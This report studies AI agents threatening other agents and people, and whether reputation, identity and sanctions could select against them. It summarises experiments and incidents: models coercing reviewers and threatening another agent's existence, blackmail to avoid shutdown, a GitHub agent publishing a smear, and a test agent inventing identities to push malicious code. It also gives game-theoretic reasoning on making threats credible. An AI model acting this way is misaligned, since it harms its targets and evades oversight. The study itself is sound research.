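# Reputation, identity and sanctions as ways to select against AI agents that make threats

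## What is a threat, and how could an ecosystem select against agents that make them?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps on someone's behalf. Most today run on large language models. An agent reads messages, calls other software, spends money and deals with other agents. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is whoever deploys and configures it, and can change, copy or withdraw it. An open agent ecosystem is a setting that agents from many developers can enter without one party approving them all. A public marketplace where any agent with a means of payment can trade is open in this sense, unlike a company's in-house team of agents.

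In a hypothetical case, a chain of dental clinics has an AI agent that buys its supplies. The chain is the agent's principal, and the outside contractor that set the agent up is its operator. Another agent, with an unfamiliar name, threatens to fill the clinics' booking page with fake appointments unless the purchasing agent transfers $100 within the hour. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to pay, but it cannot tell who runs the sender, which model the sender uses, or whether it has done this before.

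Nobody can ensure that every such stranger's developer trained it not to threaten others. Public records of conduct, identities that can be traced to someone responsible for the agent, and refusals to deal with known offenders might prevent some threats instead. Economists and computer scientists developed most of the relevant theory for human traders and computer networks, well before AI agents could spend money.

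In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion among the ways agents with different goals could come into conflict. They expect the targets to include both people and other AI systems, for instance when an attacker hacks a system to limit its resources. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can coerce one another. They treat a threat to an agent as a threat to its "functional dependencies": the task it has to complete, the tools it needs and the scores by which others judge it. An agent will act to protect these whether or not it can suffer, and in the clinics' case the harm falls on the principal anyway.

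### Threats, offers and the baseline

In this report, a threat is a statement by one agent (the threatener) that it intends to harm another agent or a person (the target) unless the target complies. The definition covers only harm that would leave the target worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, and that is useful to the threatener only as a way to pressure the target.

The wording reflects one side of an old dispute, most of which goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that coercion has three conditions. P aims to keep Q from doing something, P credibly tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and Q refrains, partly to make that consequence less likely. In the clinics example, the act P wants to prevent is keeping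 the $100.

An ordinary sale has the same structure as a threat. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or a drug company, and both make an outcome conditional on what the other party does. Telling them apart requires comparing the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with some baseline. The robber's half is "keep your wallet and I hurt you". People can normally keep their wallets without being hurt, so this is worse than the baseline and he has made a threat. A holiday salesman's half is "don't pay and you get no holiday". The customer had no holiday to begin with, so this is no worse than the baseline and he has made an offer.

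Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean what someone predicts or what someone may rightly demand. In his own example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. Measured against what the slave predicts, the proposal is an offer, because refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, but hardly anyone would call it one. Nozick therefore used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, but that would mean a power company coerces a customer when it cuts him off for not paying, since he would prefer free electricity.

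Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the usual starting point for later work, uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which usually means that the proposer would violate his rights. It coerces him only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. However, Wertheimer thought several baselines useful, depending on what is at issue in a claim of coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out.

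A court can work with a moral baseline, but a public record that takes reports from thousands of agents would struggle with one, because somebody would have to settle what each agent had a right to before any report could count. The never-dealt test requires less, and is close to Harry Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline", which an ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), presents as a reply to Nozick. Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable a standard, because a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet has only made them a poorer offer. His baseline is what people would face if the proposer played no part. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods from him at any price, and without the slave owner, nobody would beat the slave.

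The test also works when a threatener has first worsened the target's options. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance, while making sure that nobody builds a boat on which the islander could leave. The job is better than the islander's present misery, but no better than the life the islander would have had if the employer had never interfered. An agent does something similar if it floods a booking page with requests for a week and then charges to stop.

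The never-dealt test does not count hard bargaining as a threat, though some hard bargaining may be objectionable. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a theoretical paper about agents that can rewrite their own goals, imagine two parties who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. One of them will not settle for less than $80. They find this close to blackmail, and ask how it differs from a player who reasonably holds out for $50, or from a barista who will not hand over a latte without $3.95. Under the test, none of the three is making a threat, because a breakdown leaves the other side where it would have been had the two never met. The player who insists on $80 may still be greedy, and a much stronger party may be exploiting the other side rather than threatening it. Some philosophers would go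 further. Joan McGregor counts it as coercion when a stronger party takes advantage of someone who depends on it to avoid a serious evil.

The test is harder to apply to long relationships. Suppose a software supplier tells the clinics, after two years, that it will double its fee or stop the service. If they had never dealt with it, the clinics would by now have another supplier, so losing the service does leave them worse off. Whether this is a threat therefore depends on the last clause of the definition. The supplier would save the cost of the service by stopping, so it has a reason to stop apart from the pressure, and it has not made a threat. If it adds that it will delete the clinics' patient records when it leaves, which would gain it nothing, it has made one.

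The same clause separates threats from warnings and from claims of right. For Nozick, a threatener, unlike someone who gives a warning, decides on the harm partly because it will make refusal worse in the target's eyes. A hosting agent that tells the clinics their server will run out of space on Friday has not decided to cause any harm. A creditor who says "pay the invoice or we go to court" would sue to recover the money. Anyone who wants to penalize threats faces the awkward question of whether announcing the penalty is itself a threat. Purpose is the hardest part of the definition to determine from a log. One workable check, which fake appointments fail, is whether the action could have benefited the agent if the target had never heard about it in advance.

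The definition used here differs from Nozick's account of coercion in two other ways. For Nozick, coercion has to succeed, so a target that refuses has not been coerced. Here, a refused threat still counts as a threat, so that targets who refuse can report it. Bluffs count too, because the threatener has declared the intention even if it doesn't have it. There is also a moral case for counting bluffs. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful, and wrongful in a different way, than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source.

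### Why a built-in aversion may not be enough

One remedy is to train agents not to threaten anyone, and developers already do something like this when they train models to be helpful and harmless. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cautions, however, that current models' tendencies come mainly from this training and are probably a poor guide to agents trained for other purposes. It lists "coerciveness" among the properties researchers should measure in agents.

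Preventing threats would be an engineering problem if there were only one developer, but with many it depends on who takes part. Hammond and colleagues argue that, for conflict in general, a fix that requires changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help if the agents act freely and come from independent, self-interested developers. One company's safeguards apply only to its own models, and an operator who wants to extort people needs just one model without them. Operators can also undo a developer's work, because they write the instructions, choose the tools and sometimes train the model further. A mild-mannered model told to recover overdue payments by whatever works may behave differently than it did in its developer's tests.

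Even if the agent that wrote to the clinics had a firm aversion to carrying out threats, the purchasing agent, as a stranger, could not see it. A disposition is generally useful only if others can observe it, according to Miller and colleagues. For example, an agent that will never give in to blackmail discourages blackmailers only if they can see that it won't. Miller and colleagues imagine agents showing one another their code, or submitting it to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. Agents don't routinely do this today, and an operator can claim to run one agent while running another. They also warn against relying on past conduct instead. An agent that can change its goals loses less by ruining its reputation, because it can break its word and then visibly make itself trustworthy. An operator can try the same thing by swapping one configuration for another, without the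 agent having to modify itself.

One built-in measure that protects the target is a surrogate goal, which makes an agent treat a harmless event, such as the threatener burning $100 of its own money, as just as bad as a real harm that would cost the threatener the same amount. The threatener can then threaten the harmless event instead. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this on 101 scenarios with older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a three-step prompting procedure produced the intended responses far more reliably than a plain instruction. For a surrogate goal to work, the threatener has to believe that it is real. Surrogate goals make threats less harmful but leave them just as profitable, because the threatener's chance of getting paid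 stays the same.

### Deterrence and selection

Even if nothing in the agents themselves guarantees that they won't make threats, their environment can still influence them in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both lead to fewer threats.

Deterrence works when operators or agents expect threats to hurt them. The operator of the agent that wrote to the clinics might learn that agents with threats on their record lose customers, and remove the tactic. Or the agent might work this out for itself and refrain. Selection works even if nobody foresees this. Agents that threaten earn less, so their operators drop them, other people copy agents that earn more, and threatening agents become rare over time. Hammond and colleagues compare this to evolution because the choices of developers, consumers and regulators affect which models people use, ban or copy. They add that software can change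 much faster than organisms.

Deterrence can stop a first threat before anyone suffers, but it does not stop an operator who expects to get away with it or an agent that does not weigh consequences. Selection eventually works against both, but only after there have been victims, because agents become rarer only once they have made threats and been penalized for them. Selection also acts only on threats that others notice. An agent whose threats are too vague to report goes unpenalized, so a badly designed record might favor agents that make veiled threats.

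Selection does not favour decency by default either. Hammond and colleagues think competition could plausibly favour vengeful or aggressive agents, particularly where success means doing better than others. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies that had done well. Populations of Claude agents kept cooperating at a rate of about 80 to 90 percent. GPT-4 populations began at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini populations were frequently below 60 percent. The models are long out of date and the game did not involve extortion. Still, populations of the three models reached different levels of cooperation under the same inheritance rule, so it would be rash to assume that a market that selects among agents will select against those that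 make threats.

### When a threat stops paying

Whether either route works depends on whether threats pay. The following accounting is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A threatener demands an amount d. The target pays with probability p. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability q, at a cost c to itself. On average a threat then earns

p·d − (1 − p)·q·c

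Suppose the threatener demands $100, as in the clinics' case, and half of all targets pay. It follows through on half of the refusals, which costs it $20 each time in computing and effort. On average, each threat brings in $50 and costs $5, so the threatener earns $45.

Now add a record. Let a be the chance that others trace the threat to the threatener and that this becomes known, and let L be the value of the dealings that the threatener then loses. The threat stops paying when

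a·L > p·d − (1 − p)·q·c

If a is 0.3, L has to exceed $150. An agent with a steady trade has many times that to lose, but a new agent has nothing to lose.

The inequality holds for both routes, but its left side means something different in each. For deterrence, a and L are the values the operator believes, so a record can deter only operators who have heard of it. For selection, they are the actual values, averaged over many agents. An operator who wrongly thinks that nobody will trace its threats will make them, lose money, and disappear through selection, the slower route.

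Each of the mechanisms that people have proposed moves a particular term.

| Mechanism | What it changes | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that refuse to pay | lowers p | refusing may cost a single target more than paying |
| Attribution: establishing which agent, and which principal or operator, performed an act | raises a | threateners hide behind intermediaries or other agents' names |
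| Reputation system: collects reports of past conduct under a name and shows them to possible partners | raises a, and gives partners a reason to leave, which raises L | false reports; one party running many names (a sybil attack); separate parties coordinating their reports (collusion) |
| Persistent identity: a name that stays with the same accountable party and is costly to replace | keeps L from shrinking | the threatener drops the name and returns under a new one (whitewashing) |
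| Exclusion: partners or platforms refuse to deal | raises L | some partners go on dealing |
| Stake and slashing: money deposited in advance, which an enforcer confiscates after proven misconduct | adds a fixed sum to L | weak proof, or an enforcer that abuses its position |

Of these terms, changing p would do the most to deter threats with the least infrastructure. With the other numbers unchanged, a threat loses money if fewer than one target in eleven pays, even without any record. But p is the rate across all targets, so a single clinic can't lower it much by refusing to pay. It also depends on q. Targets are more likely to pay a threatener they believe will follow through, so a record that reveals who follows through could raise both p and a.

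The calculation also makes deterrence look easier than it is, in at least two ways. It uses the same value of a for paid and refused threats, although a target that has paid may prefer to keep quiet. It also counts L separately for every threat, although a threatener can lose its future business only once. If a threatener writes to ten targets in the same minute, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of exposing it, it earns $450 on average and has about a 97 percent chance of being exposed at least once. L must then exceed roughly $463 to deter it, instead of $150. With a hundred targets, L must exceed $4,500. Because a program can send extra messages with very little effort, a penalty that grows with the number of threats is much more useful than a single loss of reputation, however severe.

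## Do AI agents threaten others today?

In experiments, AI agents do threaten one another, some without being instructed to. There is much less evidence from real deployments. The two best-documented cases involve agents pressuring a person, and neither is clearly a threat as defined above.

### Agents with instructions to coerce

Smith and colleagues ran the most detailed tests. They define coercion as changing the incentives attached to another agent's options "by threatening and imposing costs". This covers more than threats, because an agent can impose a cost without first threatening to.

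In each test, the researchers gave one agent a goal and told it to coerce another agent into helping. In three of the four settings, the other agent was reviewing a data-handling proposal, code with a security flaw, or a draft research report that had to follow a pre-registered plan, and it had good reason to say no. The coercing agent could use tools to cause trouble for the reviewer or for a named person in the scenario, and the reviewer saw the effects in system alerts.

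Models differed greatly in how often they made threats. In the reviewer settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every conversation, and in 64 to 91 percent of conversations they used a tool that raised the risk of harm to the named person. The two Claude models almost never made threats. Across all four settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, all of them to write a negative review or report about the other agent's cooperation.

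When the agent attempted coercion, reviewers approved its request 14.96 percentage points more often than in comparison runs. Across all runs with the instruction to use coercion, including those in which the agent refused, the increase was 5.72 points. The corresponding increases for deception were much larger, at 35.53 and 31.20 points. The 14.96-point estimate is probably too high, because the runs in which an agent attempts coercion are not a random sample. A method that corrects for this gives 9.5 points, or about 6 with a further adjustment. Reviewers also had more chances to approve in the coercion runs, because those runs continued after a rejection, while comparison runs ended at the first decision.

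It isn't clear that the threats caused even this increase. Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly ever threatened, won approval in 18 percent of its runs. Kimi K2.6 won approval equally often while threatening in 98 percent of its runs, and Gemini and Grok won it less often. Nearly all the threatening agents also argued their case, and no reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have won approval, or that they may have given the reviewer a face-saving way to back down.

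When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in their messages 80 percent of the time. The 943 approvals that followed a threat contained only 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their consequences. If deployed agents behave similarly, a record of threats built from what targets write would mostly contain threats that failed.

In the fourth setting, two agents with no authority over each other negotiated a meeting time for their users. The coercing agent got its preferred slot in 53.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent when it was instructed to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 percent of the negotiations ended with no meeting, the worst result for both sides, which largely cancelled the gain. These conversations had a lower turn limit than the others, so the true share of breakdowns may be smaller. A threatener that wants a deal loses it when the target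 walks away, which the calculation in the previous section left out. This gives some protection to agents that trade with each other, but none to the dental clinics, because the stranger who wrote to them had no other business with them to lose.

Operators who want to extort people would give their agents much the same instruction, so these tests are a reasonable guide to what they could get from each model. The tests do not measure how often an agent would threaten on its own initiative. Smith and colleagues add that their set-up gave the coercing agent more leverage than they would expect in a well-designed, high-stakes system, and that the models may have realized they were being tested.

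### Threats without an instruction

Compassion in Machine Learning, a research group, studied threats that AI models make without being asked to, and summarized the results in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In its Manager Coercion Bench, the tested model works at a data analytics company and needs another agent, Atlas, to do a small piece of work, such as tidying a file. Only Atlas can do the work, and it always politely refuses. The tested model can write to Atlas again, report that the task failed, or falsely report that it succeeded. It rates each message it sends on a nine-step scale of pressure that goes up to threatening Atlas's existence.

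In the standard version, the tested model is a colleague with no authority over Atlas. Six models each had 30 conversations. The four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. The two Claude models did so in one of 60, during a later repeat of the test, and otherwise only rephrased the request.

The scale probably encouraged some of this, since it listed threats among the models' options. When the group hid the scale, the same four models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations, or 45 percent, down from 74. When the group also told them that they were Atlas's manager, the number rose to 166 of 240, or 69 percent. Because changing the job title had such a large effect, it is hard to treat any of these percentages as a model's natural rate of threatening.

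Some of these messages may have been warnings rather than threats. In the scenario, Atlas is decommissioned if it fails to deliver, so a colleague without authority who tells Atlas that refusing will get it shut down may be warning it about someone else's decision. If the colleague says it will arrange the shutdown itself, that is a threat. The group's counts don't separate warnings from threats.

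DeepSeek was the only model whose full reasoning the group could read. In 10 of its 30 conversations as manager, it recognized that it was probably being tested, and it tended to make existential threats in those conversations, so some of the threats may have been a kind of role-play. An explicit option to report failure almost eliminated false reports of success but did not reduce coercion.

Models have threatened people in experiments too. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall scenarios from the year before in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. They also describe four further failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, none of which was blackmail.

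### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Most of these conversations lasted a dozen turns or fewer, and agents that meet repeatedly might behave differently. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each had ten agents that could talk, trade credits and vote on rules. They could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings, though the rules prohibited all three. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

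In a simulation built by Emergence AI, nobody in the Claude town punched, stole or burned anything, but the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations. The company writes on its project web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, that peaceful Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed groups.

This is accurate but gives a lot of weight to three violations in 8,168 actions. All three came from one agent, Kade, on the tenth day, after a Gemini agent had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade sent the Gemini agent an intimidating message and stole from it twice. The message listed the fires and ended "And I'm still here". Kade retaliated but did not make a threat, because the message contained no demand and no warning of harm.

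Grok agents showed a much larger difference in the other direction. They committed violations in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with one another, and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and these figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, but they do not claim that the mixture caused the changes.

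Agents in these towns could read in the theft tool's description that the victim and anyone nearby would know who had stolen. Under the town constitution, agents remained responsible for their acts even if they changed their names, and residents could vote to punish or remove an agent. Even so, Emergence AI reported 683 crimes in the Gemini town. In terms of the earlier calculation, a was close to 1, at least for theft, so either L was small or the agents did not take it into account.

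The simulation provides little evidence about threats in particular. Akkil and colleagues list blackmail, such as "vote for my proposal, or else", as misconduct that breaks no explicit rule, but they have not yet measured it systematically. Their work on deception suggests that measuring blackmail would be difficult. An automated classifier flagged 28 cases of deception in the mixed town, and the researchers could confirm only 12 of them against the town's records. Across the towns, some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about thefts and fires. Agents have also made threats in simulations of norm enforcement, though those are more relevant to the problem of false reports.

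### Two cases on GitHub

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun used the code-sharing site GitHub to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

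The blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes this as an attempt to damage Shambaugh's reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent announced nothing in advance, so this was an attack rather than a threat. But a blackmailer could threaten the same sort of harm, and the attack worked to some extent, since about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, so part of the public record of the attack was false too.

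At first, nobody could find out who ran the agent. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, and said they had responded to complaints about it only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

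Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of uninterrupted activity, which he worked out from the account's history. Even if the agent acted without direction, responsibility is hard to divide. The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", and because the agent could edit the file, the operator did not know when that line had appeared.

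As far as is publicly known, the agent's operator lost only a GitHub account, which anyone can replace in minutes. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked for it to be shut down, and the account went inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that others could see what had happened. He had some clues to the operator's identity but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. The operator apologized, according to The Decoder.

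The second case began while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven advanced models could solve a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious incident, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

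AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. It does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary use. The report describes deception and social pressure, but no threat to harm the maintainer.

Because AISI was the operator, it could trace the activity to particular models and runs. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity, tightened its procedures and planned an outside review. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and worked with AISI to remove what they had left behind and notify the affected users. But the maintainer could see only the invented identities. Penalizing those names would have achieved little, since the agent had already considered starting again under a new one.

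### How often does this happen?

Nobody appears to know how often deployed agents threaten one another without being told to. The experiments can't provide a figure because nobody knows which of their settings most resembles an ordinary transaction between agents.

Public incidents aren't a fair sample either. People learned about these two because one target kept a blog and one operator chose to publish its findings. When one agent threatens another in a private exchange, the only record may be a log that neither operator reads.

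The companies that carry agents' messages could measure the rate of threats more directly, provided that they also counted ordinary dealings and had people check what the software flagged. That rate would matter when designing any record of conduct. If one dealing in a hundred thousand involves a genuine threat and one in ten thousand leads to a false accusation, at least ten in every eleven reports will be false.

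## Does a public record weaken a threatener or make its threats more credible?

Suppose someone builds a record of threats, and every report in it is true. Anyone can now look up the history of the stranger who wrote to the dental clinics. The stranger made twelve threats in the past month. Nine targets paid, and the stranger flooded the booking pages of the three that refused.

A supplier who reads this record will probably avoid the stranger. The clinics' purchasing agent can read it too, and learns that the threat is real and that most earlier targets thought it wiser to pay. Because the record is public, warning the supplier also means frightening the target.

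In the earlier calculation, each threat earned $45. Suppose the record raises the share of targets that pay from a half to 0.8, and the threatener now carries out every refused threat, instead of half of them, to protect its reputation. Each threat then earns 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $20 = $76. If the chance of exposure stays at 0.3, the other business the threatener puts at risk must be worth more than $253 to deter it, up from $150. A threatener with $200 of other business at risk, which would have been deterred before, would now keep making threats.

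A good record should also raise the chance of exposure. If that chance were 0.6, the threshold would be about $127, lower than where it started. So a record could raise or lower the threshold, depending partly on what it contains.

To see why, take the target's side of the calculation. Let H be the harm the threatener can do, and r the chance that it does the harm even after the target has paid. Paying is worth it when

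(q − r)·H > d

If a flood of fake appointments would cost the clinics $200, and the threatener follows through on half of refusals but never harms a target that has paid, paying and refusing have the same expected cost. Evidence that the threatener always follows through raises q, the chance that it punishes a refusal, to 1 and makes paying the better choice. Evidence that it often takes the money and floods the page anyway raises r, the chance that it harms a target that has paid. Once r is above 0.5, refusing is the better choice even if the threatener punishes every refusal. Reports of punished refusals therefore weaken a threatener only with partners, since they give targets more reason to pay, but reports of broken promises weaken it with targets as well.

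### Why carry out a threat that has already failed?

Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener immediately worse off, but the reputation it gains might make this worthwhile. Economists have studied this using models of competing shops, starting with *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978). In Selten's model, a chain has branches in many towns, and in each town a local rival decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both.

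The game fits threats well if opening a shop stands for refusing to pay, and a price war stands for carrying out the threat. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the game simple payoffs that depend on two numbers, a and b. For threats, a is the amount demanded divided by the cost of carrying out the threat, and b is the amount demanded divided by the harm to the target.

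| Outcome | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff, compared with paying |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | a | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | b |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −1 | b − 1 |

In the clinics' case, a is 100/20 = 5 and b is 100/200 = 0.5.

With a single target, the threatener backs down after a refusal, because backing down gives it 0 and punishing gives it −1. The target can work this out, so it refuses. In another equilibrium, the target pays because it expects punishment, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat. This equilibrium is implausible because it requires the target to believe that the threatener would act against its own interest.

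Selten showed that when everyone knows everyone's payoffs, a threatener facing many targets in turn can't make the later ones give in by punishing the first few, even if each target can see what happened to the ones before. The last target refuses because it knows the threatener will have nobody left to impress and will back down. Punishing the second-to-last target is then pointless too, because the last one will refuse whatever happens. The same argument applies to each earlier target, so every target refuses and the threatener never punishes anyone.

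Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption, so that targets now think there is a small chance that the threatener is "strong", meaning that it would rather carry out a threat than back down, even in a single encounter. An ordinary threatener can then pass for a strong one as long as it never backs down. If it backs down even once, everybody knows it is ordinary and nobody pays it again. Early in a long series of encounters, backing down would save $20 but lose every future payment, so the ordinary threatener punishes refusals just as a strong one would. Targets foresee this and pay from the beginning.

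Very little suspicion that the threatener is strong is enough to deter most targets in a long series. With b at one half, a target will risk refusing only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the threatener will back down. If the threatener punishes the refusal instead, later targets revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the probability that the threatener is strong at least doubles. A probability that starts at one in a thousand would exceed 1 after ten doublings, so no more than about ten targets can ever have reason to refuse, whether the series has twenty targets or twenty thousand. Those targets come at the end of the series. A threatener that demands less needs even less of a reputation. If it demands $50 for the same $200 harm, a punished refusal at least quadruples the probability, and the limit falls from about ten targets to about five.

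Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result without assuming that anyone might gain directly from a fight. In their model, rivals only suspect that the established firm might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. That suspicion is even more plausible about a program than about a person, because an operator can write "carry out every refused threat" into an agent's instructions in one line, whatever the agent's temperament.

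Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. An agent that can write to thousands of targets a day therefore has far more to gain from punishing a refusal than a blackmailer who knows two people's secrets. In their model, as the rivals' suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of a fight, but the probability that fear of a fight keeps rivals out does not. This makes it risky to judge a threatener by its record, because an agent with no punished refusals may be harmless, or it may be so frightening that nobody has refused.

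Milgrom and Roberts mention a real case that is consistent with the theory, in which early twentieth-century shipping companies ran "fighting ships" at cut prices against new competitors. But they concede that it is difficult to tell whether the companies meant to frighten off later competitors, so the case does little to confirm the theory.

Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for agents. The first is that later targets can see how the threatener treated earlier ones, which a public record makes possible even when targets don't know one another. The second is that the threatener cares about its future under the same name. Kreps and Wilson show that an ordinary threatener gives in at the first refusal if it values the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one, which is one sixth in the clinics' case. If the discount stands for the chance that the name survives until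 the next target, a platform would have to shut down more than five in six threatening names between one threat and the next before a reputation for toughness stopped being worth having.

### Whose refusal can hurt the threatener?

A reputation for ruthlessness doesn't hurt the chain store, because it wants its rivals to stay away. But most agents also sell something, and some of their customers will object to how they treat others.

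In the example above, the record raised the earnings from each threat by $31. An agent that makes ten threats therefore gains $310 from being on the record, and the record hurts it only if it expects to lose more than that in ordinary trade. Suppose a translation agent earns $5,000 a month from willing customers and occasionally threatens a competitor. Even a one in ten chance of losing a month's income is an expected loss of $500, which outweighs the $310. An agent that only extorts has no customers to lose, so if it makes a thousand threats, it gains $31,000 from the record.

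Whether a public record weakens a threatener therefore depends on how much of its income relies on partners who are free to refuse it. Besides customers, an extortionist needs somewhere to run its software, a model to run it on, a way to receive money, and perhaps accomplices. If these suppliers check the record and refuse to deal with known threateners, the record can hurt even an agent with no honest customers. Otherwise, it mostly helps the threatener by making its threats more credible.

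Targets can also refuse to read messages from known threateners. The purchasing agent could discard messages from any name with threats on its record, so the threatener's demand would never reach it. The threatener could switch to a fresh name, but that name would have no history of punishing refusals, so targets would have less reason to believe its threats. This defence works less well if the threatener can reach the target through another channel, or if the target thinks it safer to know about threats than to miss them.

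A threatener can publicize what it did to targets who refused, even if the record leaves this out. In the chain-store model, leaving it out would remove the reason to punish them, since nobody would find out later. But ransomware groups, which break into computer systems and demand money to restore the data or keep quiet about it, run websites where they publish the files of victims who did not pay. Partners have no comparable service. Where threateners already advertise in this way, an independent record gives everyone else a good deal of new information while adding little to the threateners' credibility.

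### Kidnappers and ransomware groups

Kidnapping for ransom comes close to the pure case. Kidnappers get their income from people who did not choose to deal with them, and a reputation for killing hostages when nobody pays can make the next family pay sooner. But the family also has to believe that payment will bring the hostage home. Anja Shortland's book *Kidnap* (2019) describes how much effort goes into making this trade orderly. Insurers and professional negotiators try to keep ransoms from rising, because a quick, generous payment leads kidnappers to ask for more next time. Kidnappers who expect to do more business have a reason to release hostages once they have the money. In the target's calculation, these kidnappers keep r low so that d can be high.

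Ransomware groups have the same problem, and they often never meet anyone face to face. Some offer to decrypt a sample file to prove that they can, and they promise to delete stolen data after payment. A victim cannot check that the data has been deleted, so the credibility of this promise depends almost entirely on the group's reputation.

LockBit, for some years one of the largest of these groups, depended on its reputation with both victims and affiliates, the outside criminals who carried out most of the attacks and kept most of the ransom. LockBit itself developed the software and ran the negotiation and leak sites. Victims had to believe its promises, and affiliates, who were free to leave, had to believe that it would pay them and protect their identities.

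In February 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency, working with the FBI and police from several other countries, took control of LockBit's systems. It then used the group's own leak site to publish information about LockBit. It announced that it had found data from victims who had paid, which LockBit should have deleted, and told affiliates that it had their details. These disclosures raised victims' estimate of r and, through the affiliates, raised L. They had little effect on q, because nobody had doubted that LockBit would publish a victim's files.

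The agency reported that the number of active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 within a few months. The agency was measuring the effects of its own operation, and its count doesn't show what became of the other 125, some of whom may have moved to competing groups. LockBit was back online within days and released a new version of its software in 2025. Attacking a criminal brand evidently hurts the brand, but affiliates who can take their skills elsewhere may go on extorting under another one.

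A different group, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, damaged its own reputation in March 2024. The American payments processor Change Healthcare had paid a ransom of about $22 million, and an affiliate complained that ALPHV had kept all of it. ALPHV shut down, and another group then claimed to have Change Healthcare's data and demanded more money. Later ransomware victims deciding whether to pay had a prominent example of a company that paid and still faced another demand.

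Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, although groups claimed far more victims in 2025 than in the year before. Such estimates tend to rise later, as investigators identify more of the groups' accounts, and the groups have an interest in exaggerating how many victims they have. Better backups probably explain part of the fall too. The figures are consistent with discredited promises making targets less willing to pay, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

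### Refusing to pay as a policy

A target can also build a reputation for never giving in to threats. This discourages threateners only if they believe it, and they have reason to doubt it when refusing a single threat would leave the target worse off than giving in.

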